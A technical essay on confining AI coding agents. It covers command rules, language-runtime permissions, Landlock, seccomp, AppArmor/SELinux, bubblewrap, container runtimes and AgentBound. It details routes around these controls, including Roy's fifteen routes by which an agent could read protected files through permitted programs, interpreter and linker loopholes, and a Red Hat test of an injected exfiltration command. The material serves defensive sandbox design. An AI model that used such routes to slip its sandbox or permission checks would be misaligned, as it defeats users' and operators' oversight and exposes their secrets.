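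Users who find patterns too crude can write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can block the call. A hook can apply any logic to the command, but like pattern matching, it runs before the command starts, so it cannot check what the command's child processes do.

By the tests for a grant set out earlier, a command rule is explicit only about the command's text. It gives the new process no reference to any resource and removes none of the account's ambient authority. The harness checks text that the agent writes, so the agent can forge it. If the user withdraws a rule, the change applies from the next tool call and does not affect processes already running.

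### Permissions in language runtimes

Deno and Node.js, which run JavaScript programs outside the browser, can check permissions later, when a program asks to start a subprocess, so the spelling of a shell command matters less. These checks could restrict a harness or tool written in JavaScript, but not the agent's `bash`, which runs outside both.

By default, Deno does not let a program start subprocesses. With `--allow-run=git`, the program may start only `git`. But the child does not have the parent's restrictions, and Deno warns that granting `--allow-run` "essentially invalidates the Deno security sandbox". A program that may start `deno` can start a second copy with full permissions. Deno also warns against combining this permission with write access to the directory that holds an allowed program, because the parent could then replace that program. Deno advises treating `--allow-run`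 as equivalent to `--allow-all` when deciding whether to trust the code.

Node.js restricts programs only when someone starts it with `--permission`. It then refuses to start subprocesses unless it also has `--allow-child-process`, which can't be limited to particular programs. Node.js passes its restrictions only to other Node.js processes. According to Node.js' *Command-line API*, these children receive the parent's permission flags as arguments or, since versions 24.4.0 and 22.18.0, also through an environment variable. A compiler or shell ignores this variable and runs without those limits. Node.js' *Permissions* calls the system a "seat belt" for trusted code, with no guarantee against malicious code. A program can permanently give up its right to start children, but any it has already started keep running.

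Deno's and Node.js's permissions are not capabilities, although Deno calls its error for a missing permission `NotCapable`. All code on a Deno thread has the same permissions, so a downloaded library can use everything granted to the main program. Node.js disables operations such as `fchmod` on open file descriptors because it has no path to compare with its rules. Capsicum can permit or refuse the same operations because it attaches rights to the descriptor.

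### Fifteen routes to one protected file

In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) studied how well command rules and other controls protected particular files in one real deployment. Roy uses Claude Code on a fluid flow simulator, some of whose source files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read these files, but their contents must not reach the agent, because the agent's transcript leaves the machine. Roy took the position of an ordinary user, who cannot change the harness or load a security policy into the kernel.

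Roy listed fifteen classes of route by which a protected file could reach the model. For each one, Roy judged whether the container, the permission rules, the sandbox or the agent's instruction file would refuse it. The container refused none, because the files are inside the project directory that it mounts. The instruction file can state the rule but enforces nothing. The permission rules and the sandbox divided the routes as follows:

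| Refused by | Routes | Classes of route |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | A direct read; a program that re-encodes the file as text |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Reads that involve no command name, a different path, or a program that is not on the deny list |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The harness's built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | A build recipe; a separate tool server; a hook; the compiler in another output mode; the version-control history |

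Roy's classification of 15 routes against four mechanisms rests mostly on reasoning rather than testing. Half of the 60 judgements follow immediately because the container and the instruction file block nothing. Of the other 30, Roy read four from the rule set, took five from Anthropic's documentation, and inferred 21 from that documentation and from how shells behave. Roy ran only two of the routes, a direct read and a re-encoding, both on decoy files, and both were blocked. Nobody else checked the classification.

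Each row of Roy's list also stands for a class, so five out of fifteen does not mean that a third of attempts would succeed. Some of his judgements may be out of date, because Anthropic now says that Claude Code checks files that a command reads through shell redirection, which Roy counted as outside the permission rules.

The five routes that neither mechanism covers share a cause that does not depend on the version. In each, the agent gets a program to run under a name that the rules already permit, and that program reads the file. The compiler is the clearest case, because it must be allowed to read the protected files for the project to build. Other vendors document similar gaps. Roy quotes Cursor, which makes a code editor with an agent, as saying that the agent's terminal cannot block access to files on the editor's ignore list.

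Roy also kept the history of one deny list over five weeks, during which the two protected paths stayed the same:

| Version | Rules | Distinct command names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

Adding more names could not have closed a route that involves no command name, or one that goes through a permitted program, so the falling number of new names did not mean that the list was nearly complete. The fourth revision also blocked fifteen commands for the single protected file that had previously been blocked only for the protected directory. They had been missed because the script that generated the rules kept a separate list for each target. By then the list had 556 rules, and Roy argues that people can no longer check lists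 this long by reading them. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected targets.

The rules also blocked harmless work. In seven weeks of Roy's own sessions, Claude Code refused 64 commands, counting each retry separately. Of these, 54 were composite commands in which only one part matched a rule, and the harmless parts did not run either. In a typical case, a rebuild began by deleting the old build directory, so the rule against deletion also stopped the configuration and compilation steps.

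Twenty-eight of the refusals came from rules that confined the agent to certain places, such as one directory on a remote machine, and 26 came from rules against destructive commands. Five were deliberate tests of a boundary, and only four mainly concerned a protected file. The count excludes refusals by the built-in file tools, and Roy does not treat these numbers as rates. Roy also does not report how many of the 26 destructive commands would have done damage, and some destructive commands, such as deleting an old build directory before a rebuild, are routine.

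## Kernel restrictions that pass from a process to its children

A command rule checks a command's text before the process starts, so it cannot limit what the process does afterwards. Linux can attach a restriction to the process, and every descendant inherits it. A harness usually has the child process restrict itself after `fork` and before `exec` loads `bash`. The restriction then covers `pytest`, any compiler that `pytest` starts and a `git push` hidden in a test, however the agent wrote the command. None of these processes can remove it.

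An ordinary user can apply three such restrictions without an administrator's help: `no_new_privs`, Landlock and seccomp-bpf.

### no_new_privs

A process sets the `no_new_privs` attribute by calling `prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0)`. The kernel records the attribute as a single bit for the calling thread. `fork` copies the bit, `exec` keeps it, and no call clears it. While the attribute is set, the kernel ignores a program file's set-user-ID bit and any Linux capabilities attached to the file at each `exec`. If an agent with this attribute runs `sudo apt install`, `sudo` starts as an ordinary user and fails.

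The attribute doesn't remove any access a process already has, so the process can still read the user's private key. It also blocks only privileges gained through exec. In the kernel guide *Landlock*, the feature's maintainer, Salaün (2026), points out that a process can still create a user namespace and hold every Linux capability inside it.

Landlock and seccomp both require unprivileged callers to set the no_new_privs bit. Without it, a user could restrict a process and then have it start a set-user-ID program, which would run as root under limits its programmers never expected. Salaün describes such programs as potential confused deputies. *Making NoNewPrivs the default* (Kukuk, 2026) reports on an effort to turn the bit on across a whole Linux distribution.

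### Landlock: directories, ports and signals

Landlock removes ambient authority from a process, in three calls:

1. `landlock_create_ruleset` lists the kinds of action the ruleset will control, such as writing files or connecting over TCP. Landlock leaves any action not on this list alone.
2. `landlock_add_rule` allows some of those actions on one port, or on one directory and everything beneath it. The caller identifies the directory by an open descriptor.
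3. `landlock_restrict_self` applies the ruleset to the calling thread.

The kernel stores a thread's Landlock restrictions as a read-only "domain" in the thread's credentials (Salaün, *Landlock LSM*, 2026). New threads and child processes inherit the domain, and exec does not change it. When a restricted process opens a file, the kernel looks for rules on the file and on each directory above it. Files opened before the restrictions applied stay usable, so the harness must still close any descriptor it does not mean to pass on.

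A restricted process can apply another ruleset, which the kernel adds as a new layer. Within a layer, one matching rule is enough to allow an action, but every layer has to allow it. Suppose the harness restricts the Python agent's shell, and a test run then restricts itself further:

| | `/usr` | `/project` | `/project/scratch` | Package cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from the harness | Read, execute | Read, write | Read, write | Read, write |
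| Layer 2, from the test run | Read, execute | Read | Read, write | Read, write |
| Layer 3, from a test helper | Read, execute | Read, write | Read, write | Read |
| What the helper can do | Read, execute | Read | Read, write | Read |

The helper's own ruleset allows writing to `/project`, but layer 2 still blocks the write. A thread can have at most 16 layers. A long-lived shell would soon reach that limit if it restricted itself again for every command. Restricting only the child process for each command avoids this.

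This design causes two problems for agents. A layer cannot express exceptions, so a harness that protects `.git/hooks`, where a planted script would later run with the user's full authority, must list every other directory in `/project` as writable. The shell must also hold every right its children will need, because a child can only lose rights. If the tests use the GPU, the shell needs access to it, and every package's install script gets the same access unless something restricts that script first. A wrapper around `pip` could restrict it, but nothing forces the agent to use the wrapper.

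Landlock also does not stop a process with read-only access from changing a file's permissions or owner, because it cannot yet restrict `chmod`, `chown` or several related calls. A test run with read-only access to the shared package cache could not alter a package's contents, but it could make the package unreadable to the second agent if both containers' processes run under the account that owns the package's files.

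### What the execute right controls

Landlock has a separate right to execute a file, which the kernel checks at exec. If the harness grants it for `/usr` but not for `/project`, a program that the agent compiles in the project directory won't start in the normal way. To start `pytest`, a process needs the right for both the script and the Python interpreter.

A list of the programs an agent may start doesn't restrict the scripts those programs run. If the list includes Python, the agent can run any Python script it can write. When the agent runs `python job.py`, the kernel executes only Python, which then reads `job.py`, and the kernel treats that read like reading any other text file. With `python -c`, the agent can put the code in the command itself, without a file. Allowing `bash`, Node.js or `make` has the same effect for the scripts they run.

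Compiled programs have a similar loophole. Most of them need the dynamic linker, a small program that loads shared libraries. A user can run the linker directly with another program's path, and it will load that program into memory. Landlock then checks the execute right for the linker but only the read right for the other program.

When an agent has an interpreter, most of the protection comes from the file and network rules, which apply to any code the interpreter runs. The execute right is still useful for narrow tools that need one or two compiled programs and no interpreter.

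### Network, signals and Landlock versions

Landlock's network rules filter connections by port, not by address. A rule that allows outgoing connections to port 443 lets `pip` reach the package registry, but also lets an install script send the project's source code to any other web server on that port. Sandboxes that need to distinguish between servers therefore send traffic through a proxy.

With signal scoping, a process can send signals only to processes in its own domain or in domains nested inside it. The shell could stop a test run that had added its own layer, but the test run couldn't stop the shell or an unrelated process that was occupying the GPU under the same account. The scope allows no exceptions. Landlock automatically applies a similar limit to `ptrace`, the call that debuggers use to control another process. Without this limit, a restricted process could take over an unrestricted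 one and act through it.

Which of these controls are available depends on the version of Landlock's interface (its ABI) that the kernel supports:

| ABI version | Control it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Opening, creating, removing and executing files |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 5 | Control commands to devices, all or none for each device file |
| 6 | Signals and abstract Unix sockets, which have no path |
| 9 | Unix sockets that have a path |
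| 10 | UDP ports |
| 12 | Use of Linux capabilities and namespaces |

Salaün recommends that programs check which version of Landlock the kernel supports and skip any restrictions it lacks. This is sensible for a program guarding against its own bugs, since some protection is better than none. But a harness that does this with an untrusted agent can provide a much weaker sandbox on an older kernel without reporting an error. According to Landlock's newsletter, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 included features up to version 5, so Landlock there could not limit signals or UDP traffic. A harness that depends on either restriction should check the version and refuse to start if it is too old.

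Version 12 is the current one in Salaün's guide, dated October 2026, but it is probably not in a finished kernel yet. Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, and Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, lists a version 11 flag for that release. Version 12 would then belong to Linux 7.4. Torvalds (2026) announced the second release candidate of Linux 7.4 on 8 November in *Linux 7.4-rc2*.

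Version 12 exists because user namespaces expose parts of the kernel that ordinary users could not otherwise reach. Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock*, lists vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit only with Linux capabilities gained through these namespaces, including two from 2026 known as "Dirty Frag" and "Fragnesia". Advisories recommended turning off unprivileged user namespaces for the whole machine as a temporary fix. With version 12, a harness can block them for the agent's processes only.

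### seccomp-bpf: filters on system calls

Landlock's rules apply to objects such as directories, while a seccomp filter applies to the system calls a process makes. The filter is a short program without loops, written in BPF, a simple instruction set. A process installs it with the `seccomp` call, and the kernel checks it, attaches it to the thread and runs it before every later system call. The filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the calling instruction and the six arguments as plain numbers. Depending on the filter's result, the kernel allows the call, returns an error, kills the process or passes the decision to a supervisor outside the sandbox.

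Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in place after exec. A process may add more filters if its existing ones allow the system call that installs them. When filters return different results, the kernel applies the strictest one.

A filter can refuse `execve` and its variant `execveat` altogether, but it cannot allow `git` while refusing a cryptocurrency miner. The filter receives the memory address of the program's name but cannot read the text stored there. Even if it could, the check would be unsafe, because another thread could change the name after the filter read it and before the kernel did.

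Even a complete ban on exec is awkward to apply, because the harness has to call exec once to load the untrusted program, and a ban installed beforehand would block that call. The program therefore has to install the filter itself after it starts. This suits a trusted Python worker that loads its libraries, gives up exec and then runs the agent's code inside its own process, but not an agent's shell, which mainly starts other programs.

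Bans on creating processes have the same limit. The older call `clone` creates both threads and processes, and its flags are passed as a number, so a filter can allow threads and refuse processes. The newer `clone3` takes a pointer to its flags, which a filter can't read. Filters commonly report `clone3` as missing, so the standard C library falls back to `clone`.

Filters also miss operations that a program submits through io_uring, a queue it shares with the kernel, because those operations are not separate system calls. To stop a program from making connections, a filter must block the creation of these queues as well as `connect`.

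### AppArmor and SELinux: new permissions at exec

Under all three mechanisms above, a child can add restrictions but never remove the ones it inherits. AppArmor and SELinux, however, can replace a process's permissions when it loads a new program, so a child may have rights that its parent lacks. An administrator has to write the AppArmor or SELinux policy and load it into the kernel.

An AppArmor profile lists the files and other resources a program may use. For each program that it may start, the profile also gives an execution mode:

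| Mode | Permissions after exec |
|---|---|
| `ix` | The caller's profile continues |
| `px` | The new program's own profile applies |
| `cx` | A profile defined inside the caller's profile applies |
| `ux` | No profile applies |

An agent's shell should have no `ux` rules, since each one lets it start a program outside the sandbox. The capitalized forms (`Px`, `Cx`, `Ux`) also make the system discard dangerous environment variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`, which loads a library of the caller's choice into the new program. With plain `cx`, an agent could set `LD_PRELOAD` and run its own code under the compiler's profile.

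For the agent with the Python project, an administrator could write these profiles:

| Profile | Files | GPU | Programs it may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Read and write the project | No | File utilities with `ix`; `gcc` with `Cx` into the compiler profile; `pytest` and Python with `Cx` into the test profile |
| Compiler | Read source and installed packages, write the build directory | No | The assembler and linker, with `ix` |
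| Test runner | Read the project and the build, write a scratch directory | Yes | Python and test helpers, with `ix` |

The shell, the compiler and the tests may not use the network. When `bash` starts `gcc`, the kernel finds the compiler's path in the shell's profile and switches the new process to the compiler profile. The assembler that `gcc` starts keeps the compiler profile, while `bash` stays under its own. The tests can use the GPU even though the shell can't open it, an arrangement that Landlock cannot support.

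The agent writes the tests, so it can run any code under the test profile, including code that uses the GPU. A process under that profile cannot change the source code, but the agent can still do both by running separate commands. It can also pass data between those commands through files. For example, the shell can read what a test left in the scratch directory.

AppArmor selects a profile by the program's path and ignores its arguments, which also causes a problem with interpreters. An administrator could add a profile for `pip` with network access, and AppArmor would apply it when the agent ran the `pip` script by name. But `python -m pip` and `python -m pytest` both start Python, so they have to share one profile. The test profile is the safer choice because it has no network access, but it makes `python -m pip install` fail.

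SELinux makes the same kind of switch using labels instead of paths. Every process runs in a domain and every file has a type. For the shell to start the compiler in a new domain, the policy must let the shell's domain execute files of the compiler's type, let it switch to the compiler's domain, and name the compiler's type as an entry point to the compiler's domain. Another rule makes the switch automatic. A label stays with a file when someone renames it, but an AppArmor rule applies to whatever file is at the path, so an agent that can overwrite that file can run its own program under the profile meant for the original.

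These switches conflict with `no_new_privs`. Salaün notes that the attribute blocks profile changes that would raise privileges. Moving from the shell profile to the test profile is such a change because it adds access to the GPU. A harness running as an ordinary user must set `no_new_privs` to use Landlock or seccomp, so it generally can't make that switch. SELinux policy can explicitly allow it, or a trusted launcher outside the sandbox, like Fuchsia's, can start the tests.

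### bubblewrap, Seatbelt and sandbox-runtime

Tools that developers install on their own laptops may have to work without an administrator, so they mostly use restrictions that any user can apply. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, an open-source tool that Claude Code uses for its sandbox, runs a command with limits on which files and network servers it can access.

On Linux, sandbox-runtime uses bubblewrap, a small launcher that creates new namespaces, assembles a file system from the directories its caller lists, sets `no_new_privs` and executes the command. All the command's descendants stay in those namespaces. The command cannot see directories that the caller left out. Bubblewrap can also mount a read-only directory inside a writable one, which solves the `.git/hooks` problem that Landlock does not solve. sandbox-runtime protects Git hooks and shell start-up files this way.

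The command's network namespace has no connection to the outside. Proxies outside the sandbox check each requested host name against an allowlist, and a relay inside the sandbox reaches them through Unix sockets. Without a further restriction, the agent could also connect to other Unix sockets, such as the one that controls Docker. To prevent this, sandbox-runtime starts the relay, installs a seccomp filter that blocks the creation of Unix sockets, and only then executes the agent's command. The filter can check the socket type because it is a plain number, but it could not allow one socket path and refuse another, because `connect` takes a pointer to the address. It also does not affect open sockets that the command inherits.

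On macOS, sandbox-runtime writes a profile for Seatbelt, the sandbox in Apple's kernel, and starts the command with `sandbox-exec`. The profile limits file access by path and allows network connections to the local proxy. Child processes inherit the profile. Seatbelt profiles can also allow or deny exec by path, which seccomp cannot do, but permission to start Python covers every Python script. Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, but agent tools still depend on it.

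Both versions put one boundary around the whole command, so if the agent chains installation and testing in a single line, an install script and a test have the same permissions.

Bubblewrap normally relies on unprivileged user namespaces, which the 2026 advisories recommended turning off. Following that advice protects the kernel from every local user but may also disable the agents' sandbox. Landlock doesn't need user namespaces, but a process with Landlock file restrictions cannot mount anything. A tool that uses both Bubblewrap and Landlock therefore has to build the file system before applying Landlock.

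### nono and the word "capability"

nono, a sandboxing library built on Landlock and Seatbelt, describes itself as "capability-based". A program creates a `CapabilitySet`, adds entries such as `allow_read("/path/to/read")` or `allow_execute("/usr/bin/ls")`, and applies the set to itself. The step is irreversible and covers all child processes. TNG's *nono*, the README of a fork of the project, adds that a local proxy filters network hosts. It also warns that the software is an early alpha without a security audit.

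On Linux, the path permissions pass some of the five tests for a grant:

- They are explicit for the first process, because its programmer listed each path. Its descendants get the same permissions merely by having that parent.
- A process cannot add to its own list, but it holds no unforgeable reference either. It opens files by name, and the kernel checks the name against the list.
- They are attenuable, since a child can add a stricter Landlock layer.
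- They are not delegable. A process can pass an open descriptor to an unrelated process, as on any Linux system, but not its permission to open a path.
- They are not revocable while the process runs. The library has no call for withdrawing a path from outside.

So a `CapabilitySet` is closer to an access list attached to a process tree than to Dennis and Van Horn's list of references. It is still valuable because it removes most of the account's ambient authority over files, which ordinary Linux does not do. nono's claim that unauthorised operations are "structurally impossible" is too strong, because Landlock does not control `chmod` and both systems depend on a kernel without exploitable bugs.

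A newer feature comes closer to real capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, each tool call can have its own file and network permissions, which expire when the call finishes. The tool receives a "phantom" credential instead of a real key. When the tool contacts an approved service, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real key and inserts it into the request. The phantom credential refers to a particular key without revealing it, and the proxy could stop accepting the credential at any time. The credential is unforgeable only if other processes cannot guess or copy it. File permissions do not pass through a proxy, so the harness can withdraw access to a directory during a call only by ending the process and starting another without that access.

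## How container runtimes apply permissions when a container starts

A container runtime combines most of the restrictions described so far and applies them before the container's first program runs. The agent's shell, `pip` and `pytest` inherit these restrictions. A mistake at this stage therefore affects everything in the container, and some mistakes, like the file descriptor that runc left open, also expose the host.

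### From the configuration file to the first program

The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body, publishes a specification so that Docker, Kubernetes and other tools can use different runtimes in the same way. The caller gives the runtime a directory that holds the container's files and a `config.json` with its settings. The OCI's *Runtime and Lifecycle* divides starting a container into two operations. `create` sets up everything specified in `config.json` without running the user's program, and `start` runs the program. Changes to `config.json` after `create` have no effect on that container, so an operator cannot take away an agent's GPU by editing the file.

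When the configuration turns on `no_new_privs`, runc works in roughly this order:

1. It starts a helper process and puts it in the container's cgroup.
2. The helper joins any existing namespaces that the configuration names and creates the new ones.
3. It mounts the container's file systems and makes them its root.
4. It registers the AppArmor profile, then hides or write-protects sensitive paths.
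5. It sets `no_new_privs`.
6. It drops the Linux capabilities that the configuration doesn't grant and switches to the configured user account.
7. It installs the seccomp filter.
8. It waits for `start`.
9. It closes every file descriptor not meant for the container and calls exec to load the first program.

*Container Specification*, a design document for runc, requires the cgroup to come first so that no process escapes its limits.

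runc creates the user namespace first because the kernel uses it to decide what the process may do to the other new namespaces. A running process cannot move into a new process ID (PID) namespace, since its own ID would change, so runc has to create a child process there. Another process has to write the table that maps user IDs, so runc needs three processes in total, as Aleksa Sarai explains in a source code comment.

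Mounting comes before step 6 because it needs powers that the helper later gives up. The AppArmor profile takes effect only at the next exec, so it does not interfere with the rest of the set-up.

When runc installs the seccomp filter depends on whether `no_new_privs` is set. If it isn't, installing a filter is a privileged operation, so runc has to do it before dropping Linux capabilities. The filter must then allow all the system calls runc makes afterwards, including those that change the user account. If `no_new_privs` is set, runc can install the filter near the end of startup, so the filter can be stricter. It must still allow the exec call that loads the first program, so it cannot stop an agent from starting other programs.

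runc closes the descriptors at the very end because the earlier steps use them. A comment in the source cites CVE-2024-21626 as the reason for this step.

### When a step fails, and when someone leaves a setting out

If a runtime cannot apply a setting, the Open Container Initiative requires it to report an error and create no container. Runtimes also run extra programs, called hooks, at fixed points, for example to attach a device. If a hook fails, the runtime must stop and destroy the container, unless the hook runs after the container is gone. runc also kills its helper process if the helper's parent process dies during set-up.

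This is stricter than Salaün's recommendation for Landlock, where a program skips the restrictions that its kernel does not support. The OCI specification makes one exception, for Linux capabilities. If the configuration lists a capability that the runtime cannot grant, opencontainers' *config.md* requires the runtime to log a warning and continue. This is safe because the container ends up with fewer privileges than the configuration specified.

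The rule does not help when someone forgets a setting. According to crun's *config-linux.md*, if the configuration doesn't list a type of namespace, the container uses the runtime's own namespace of that type. This is normally the host's, so a container whose configuration omits the PID namespace still works, but its processes can see every process on the machine.

Runtimes can also mishandle a setting that the configuration omits. In *[youki] Fixing bounding capabilities leak when `config.json` omits the capability set*, the programmer yawkar describes such a bug in youki, another runtime. The bounding set limits the Linux capabilities a process can gain through exec. When `config.json` omitted this set, youki let the container keep Linux capabilities that it should have dropped. The fix treats a missing set as empty.

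### A configuration for the Python agent

This fragment covers the first agent in the running example. A real `config.json` cannot contain comments, and an NVIDIA GPU needs a few more device files than the one shown.

```
{
  "process": {
    "args": ["/usr/bin/bash"],       // the first program
    "cwd": "/project",
    "env": ["PATH=/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin"],  // no API keys
    "user": { "uid": 1000, "gid": 1000 },
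    "capabilities": {                // no Linux capabilities
      "bounding": [], "permitted": [], "effective": [],
      "inheritable": [], "ambient": []
    },
    "noNewPrivileges": true,         // sudo cannot gain power
    "apparmorProfile": "python-agent"
  },
  "root": { "path": "rootfs", "readonly": true },
  "mounts": [
    { "destination": "/project",
      "source": "/srv/agent-a/project",
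      "options": ["bind", "rw", "nosuid", "nodev"] },
    { "destination": "/cache",       // the second agent mounts it too
      "source": "/srv/package-cache",
      "options": ["bind", "rw", "nosuid", "nodev", "noexec"] }
  ],
  "linux": {
    "namespaces": [
      { "type": "mount" }, { "type": "pid" }, { "type": "ipc" },
      { "type": "uts" }, { "type": "cgroup" },
      { "type": "network",           // join one that already exists
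        "path": "/var/run/netns/agent-a" }
    ],
    "cgroupsPath": "/agents/a",
    "devices": [                     // make the GPU's file appear
      { "path": "/dev/nvidia0", "type": "c",
        "major": 195, "minor": 0 }
    ],
    "resources": { "devices": [      // refuse all, then allow the GPU
      { "allow": false, "access": "rwm" },
      { "allow": true, "type": "c", "major": 195,
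        "minor": 0, "access": "rw" }
    ] },
    "seccomp": {
      "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "syscalls": [ { "names": ["io_uring_setup"],
                      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO" } ]
    }
  }
}
```

Only `args` names a program, and it names only the first one to run. `bash` can then start any program that the mounted files, the AppArmor profile and the filter allow. The `noexec` option stops the agent from directly executing a file in the cache, but Python can still read a script there and run it.

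The network entry has a `path`, so runc joins a namespace that somebody prepared earlier, for example one whose only exit is a proxy. A container can join another container's namespaces in the same way. Suppose the first process of the agent's container has number 5120 on the host. A monitoring container could include these entries:

```
"namespaces": [
  { "type": "pid",     "path": "/proc/5120/ns/pid" },
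  { "type": "network", "path": "/proc/5120/ns/net" },
  { "type": "mount" }
]
```

The monitor would see the agent's processes and use the agent's network interfaces, but have its own file system. It would use the host's IPC namespace, which covers shared memory and message queues, because this list leaves out that namespace.

Joining a running container is also risky for the runtime, because processes already inside may be hostile and can see runc's helper process when it enters. runc therefore marks the helper so that they can't inspect it and reach the host's resources through it.

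### What shared namespaces expose in Kubernetes

Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod always run on the same machine. Its settings determine which namespaces the runtime joins:

| Setting | What a container in the pod can reach |
|---|---|
| Default | The pod's network interfaces, including services that listen only on `localhost`, and the pod's shared memory |
| `shareProcessNamespace: true` | The processes of every container in the pod |
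| `hostPID: true` | Every process on the machine |
| `hostNetwork: true` | The machine's network interfaces and its `localhost` services |
| `hostIPC: true` | The machine's shared memory and message queues |

Processes that share a process namespace can normally list each other and read each other's command lines, which sometimes contain passwords. A process can send another a signal only if both run under the same user account or the sender has the Linux capability `CAP_KILL`.

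A process that inspects another can read its environment variables and memory. The kernel usually allows this if both processes run under the same account and the target has no Linux capability that the reader lacks. The reader can also reach files in the target's container through `/proc/<number>/root`, which links to the root directory of the process with that number, even though the containers have separate mount namespaces. If the harness runs in one container of a pod and the agent's shell in another, `shareProcessNamespace` could therefore expose the harness's API key to the agent.

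With `hostPID`, the first agent could stop the second agent's test run if both containers use user ID 1000. A container that runs as the host's root user could stop the host's services. AppArmor and SELinux can block signals and inspection, but running each container under a different user ID prevents much of this even without them.

A user namespace adds protection because the kernel checks a process's Linux capabilities against the user namespace that owns the resource. In the runc discussion *Some namespace path joining errors together with user ns*, a commenter explains that if a container joins an existing IPC namespace and then creates a new user namespace, it has no capabilities over that IPC namespace.

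### One container, one set of permissions

The settings above apply to the whole container, so the install, build and test steps still share one set of permissions. An operator can separate the steps in three ways:

| | A container for each tool | A sandbox inside the container | A security profile for each process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can separate | Files, devices, network and processes | Whatever the inner tool supports | Files, devices and network, according to the policy |
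| Can a tool have access that the shell lacks? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main cost | Start-up time, and shared directories for passing files | May require a looser outer container | Someone must write the policy and load it into the kernel |
| Typical failure | The harness puts two jobs in one container | The agent runs a tool without the wrapper | Two jobs share an interpreter and so a profile |

A sandbox inside a container can conflict with the container's own restrictions. Creating most kinds of namespace requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, according to *namespaces(7)*, but creating a user namespace requires no privilege. bubblewrap therefore starts by creating a user namespace, which Docker's default seccomp filter prevents in an ordinary container. Relaxing the filter lets bubblewrap work but also exposes the kernel code behind the vulnerabilities of 2026, whereas Landlock works with the filter unchanged.

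runc can start a new process in a running container and give that process its own settings. `runc exec --cap` gives the process chosen Linux capabilities, and runc's tests check that these capabilities are added to only some of the process's capability sets. Other options set the user account and AppArmor profile. To apply process-level profiles, a harness could use this command to start each test run under a profile that includes the GPU, while the shell's profile leaves it out. The shell's `no_new_privs` attribute would not prevent this, because the new process doesn't descend from the shell.

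A Kubernetes exec request specifies a container and a command but none of these options. A harness that works through Kubernetes therefore has to use separate containers, an inner sandbox or its own launcher.

### AgentBound: one container for each tool server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs each tool server in a separate container. These servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Many MCP servers run as subprocesses of the agent on the user's machine and inherit all its authority.

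Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, chosen from a vocabulary of 18 entries. The researchers based the vocabulary on Android's permissions and added entries for desktop systems. They call the entries capabilities, but an entry such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` names a type of access, not a particular file.

AgentBound makes the manifest's generic entries specific when the agent starts the server. Suppose a documentation tool's manifest lists reading files and outgoing network access. The user approves read-only access to a particular directory and network access to one web address. AgentBound mounts the directory in a Docker container, looks up the web address's IP addresses, and sets the container's firewall to block all others. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops.

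The vocabulary also has entries for running commands (`mcp.ac.system.exec`) and managing processes, but Bühler and colleagues describe fine-grained enforcement only for files, environment variables and the network. Unlike permission to read files, which becomes a list of directories, permission to run commands doesn't become a list of programs. So if the tool server is a shell, `pip` and `pytest` share one set of permissions.

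AgentBound also installs the server's package inside the container before it restricts the network. A malicious install script could therefore send out any secret already in the container, although the file mounts would still limit what it could read.

To spare developers from writing manifests, the researchers had language models generate them for 296 popular servers. They sent manifests to 96 projects, of which 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 did not reply. The researchers report that 80.9 percent of the manifests were accurate according to the servers' developers, but this figure counts only the 21 projects that decided.

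Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests agreed with them on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4 percent. Most servers need only a few kinds of access, so much of that agreement is on entries that neither version included. The number of manifests that matched exactly, 28 of 48, is more informative. In 23 of the 29 differences, the generated manifest lacked an entry, which would make a server fail rather than give it extra access.

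In the security tests, AgentBound stopped two of four malicious servers from a public collection. Both tried to contact an unapproved address. It did not stop an attack on a database that the server was allowed to use, or a tool description that led the model to misuse a different tool. It stopped six of ten further servers from a security challenge, and partly stopped a seventh. A researcher approved the concrete permissions for each test, and ordinary users may be less careful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of its permission prompts.

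The containers added 89 to 433 milliseconds to a server's start-up, excluding installation, and less than a millisecond to each later operation. The start-up delay is negligible for a server that runs all session. It would add up for a harness that starts a new container for every shell command, though it is small compared with a long test run.

### When a second kernel creates the processes

With runc, the host's kernel creates every process in the container. Kata Containers instead runs each pod in a microVM, where a program sets up the containers using the virtual machine's own kernel. When `bash` forks in one of these containers, the virtual machine's kernel creates the child process, and only the virtual machine is visible from the host. gVisor's substitute kernel also handles `fork` and `exec` and keeps its own list of processes.

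A host security policy can still restrict the virtual machine or the gVisor process as a whole, but it cannot switch profiles when `bash` starts `gcc` inside it. Rules for individual subprocesses must apply inside the virtual machine or gVisor, and they work only if the inner kernel supports them.

In July 2026, Red Hat tested how a microVM and process-level restrictions complement each other. It ran the same coding agent in three pods. One used Kata Containers, and another used runc with NVIDIA OpenShell, a sandbox that combines Landlock, seccomp and `no_new_privs` with a proxy for network traffic. The last pod ran OpenShell inside Kata. Red Hat tried two attacks on each:

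| | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending environment variables to an outside listener | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploiting CVE-2026-31431, a kernel flaw | Blocked | Corruption reached another container | Blocked |

For the first attack, Red Hat simulated an injected instruction by running the command directly instead of waiting for the model to follow it. Kata let the traffic through, but OpenShell's proxy blocked it because the policy allowed connections only to the server running the model.

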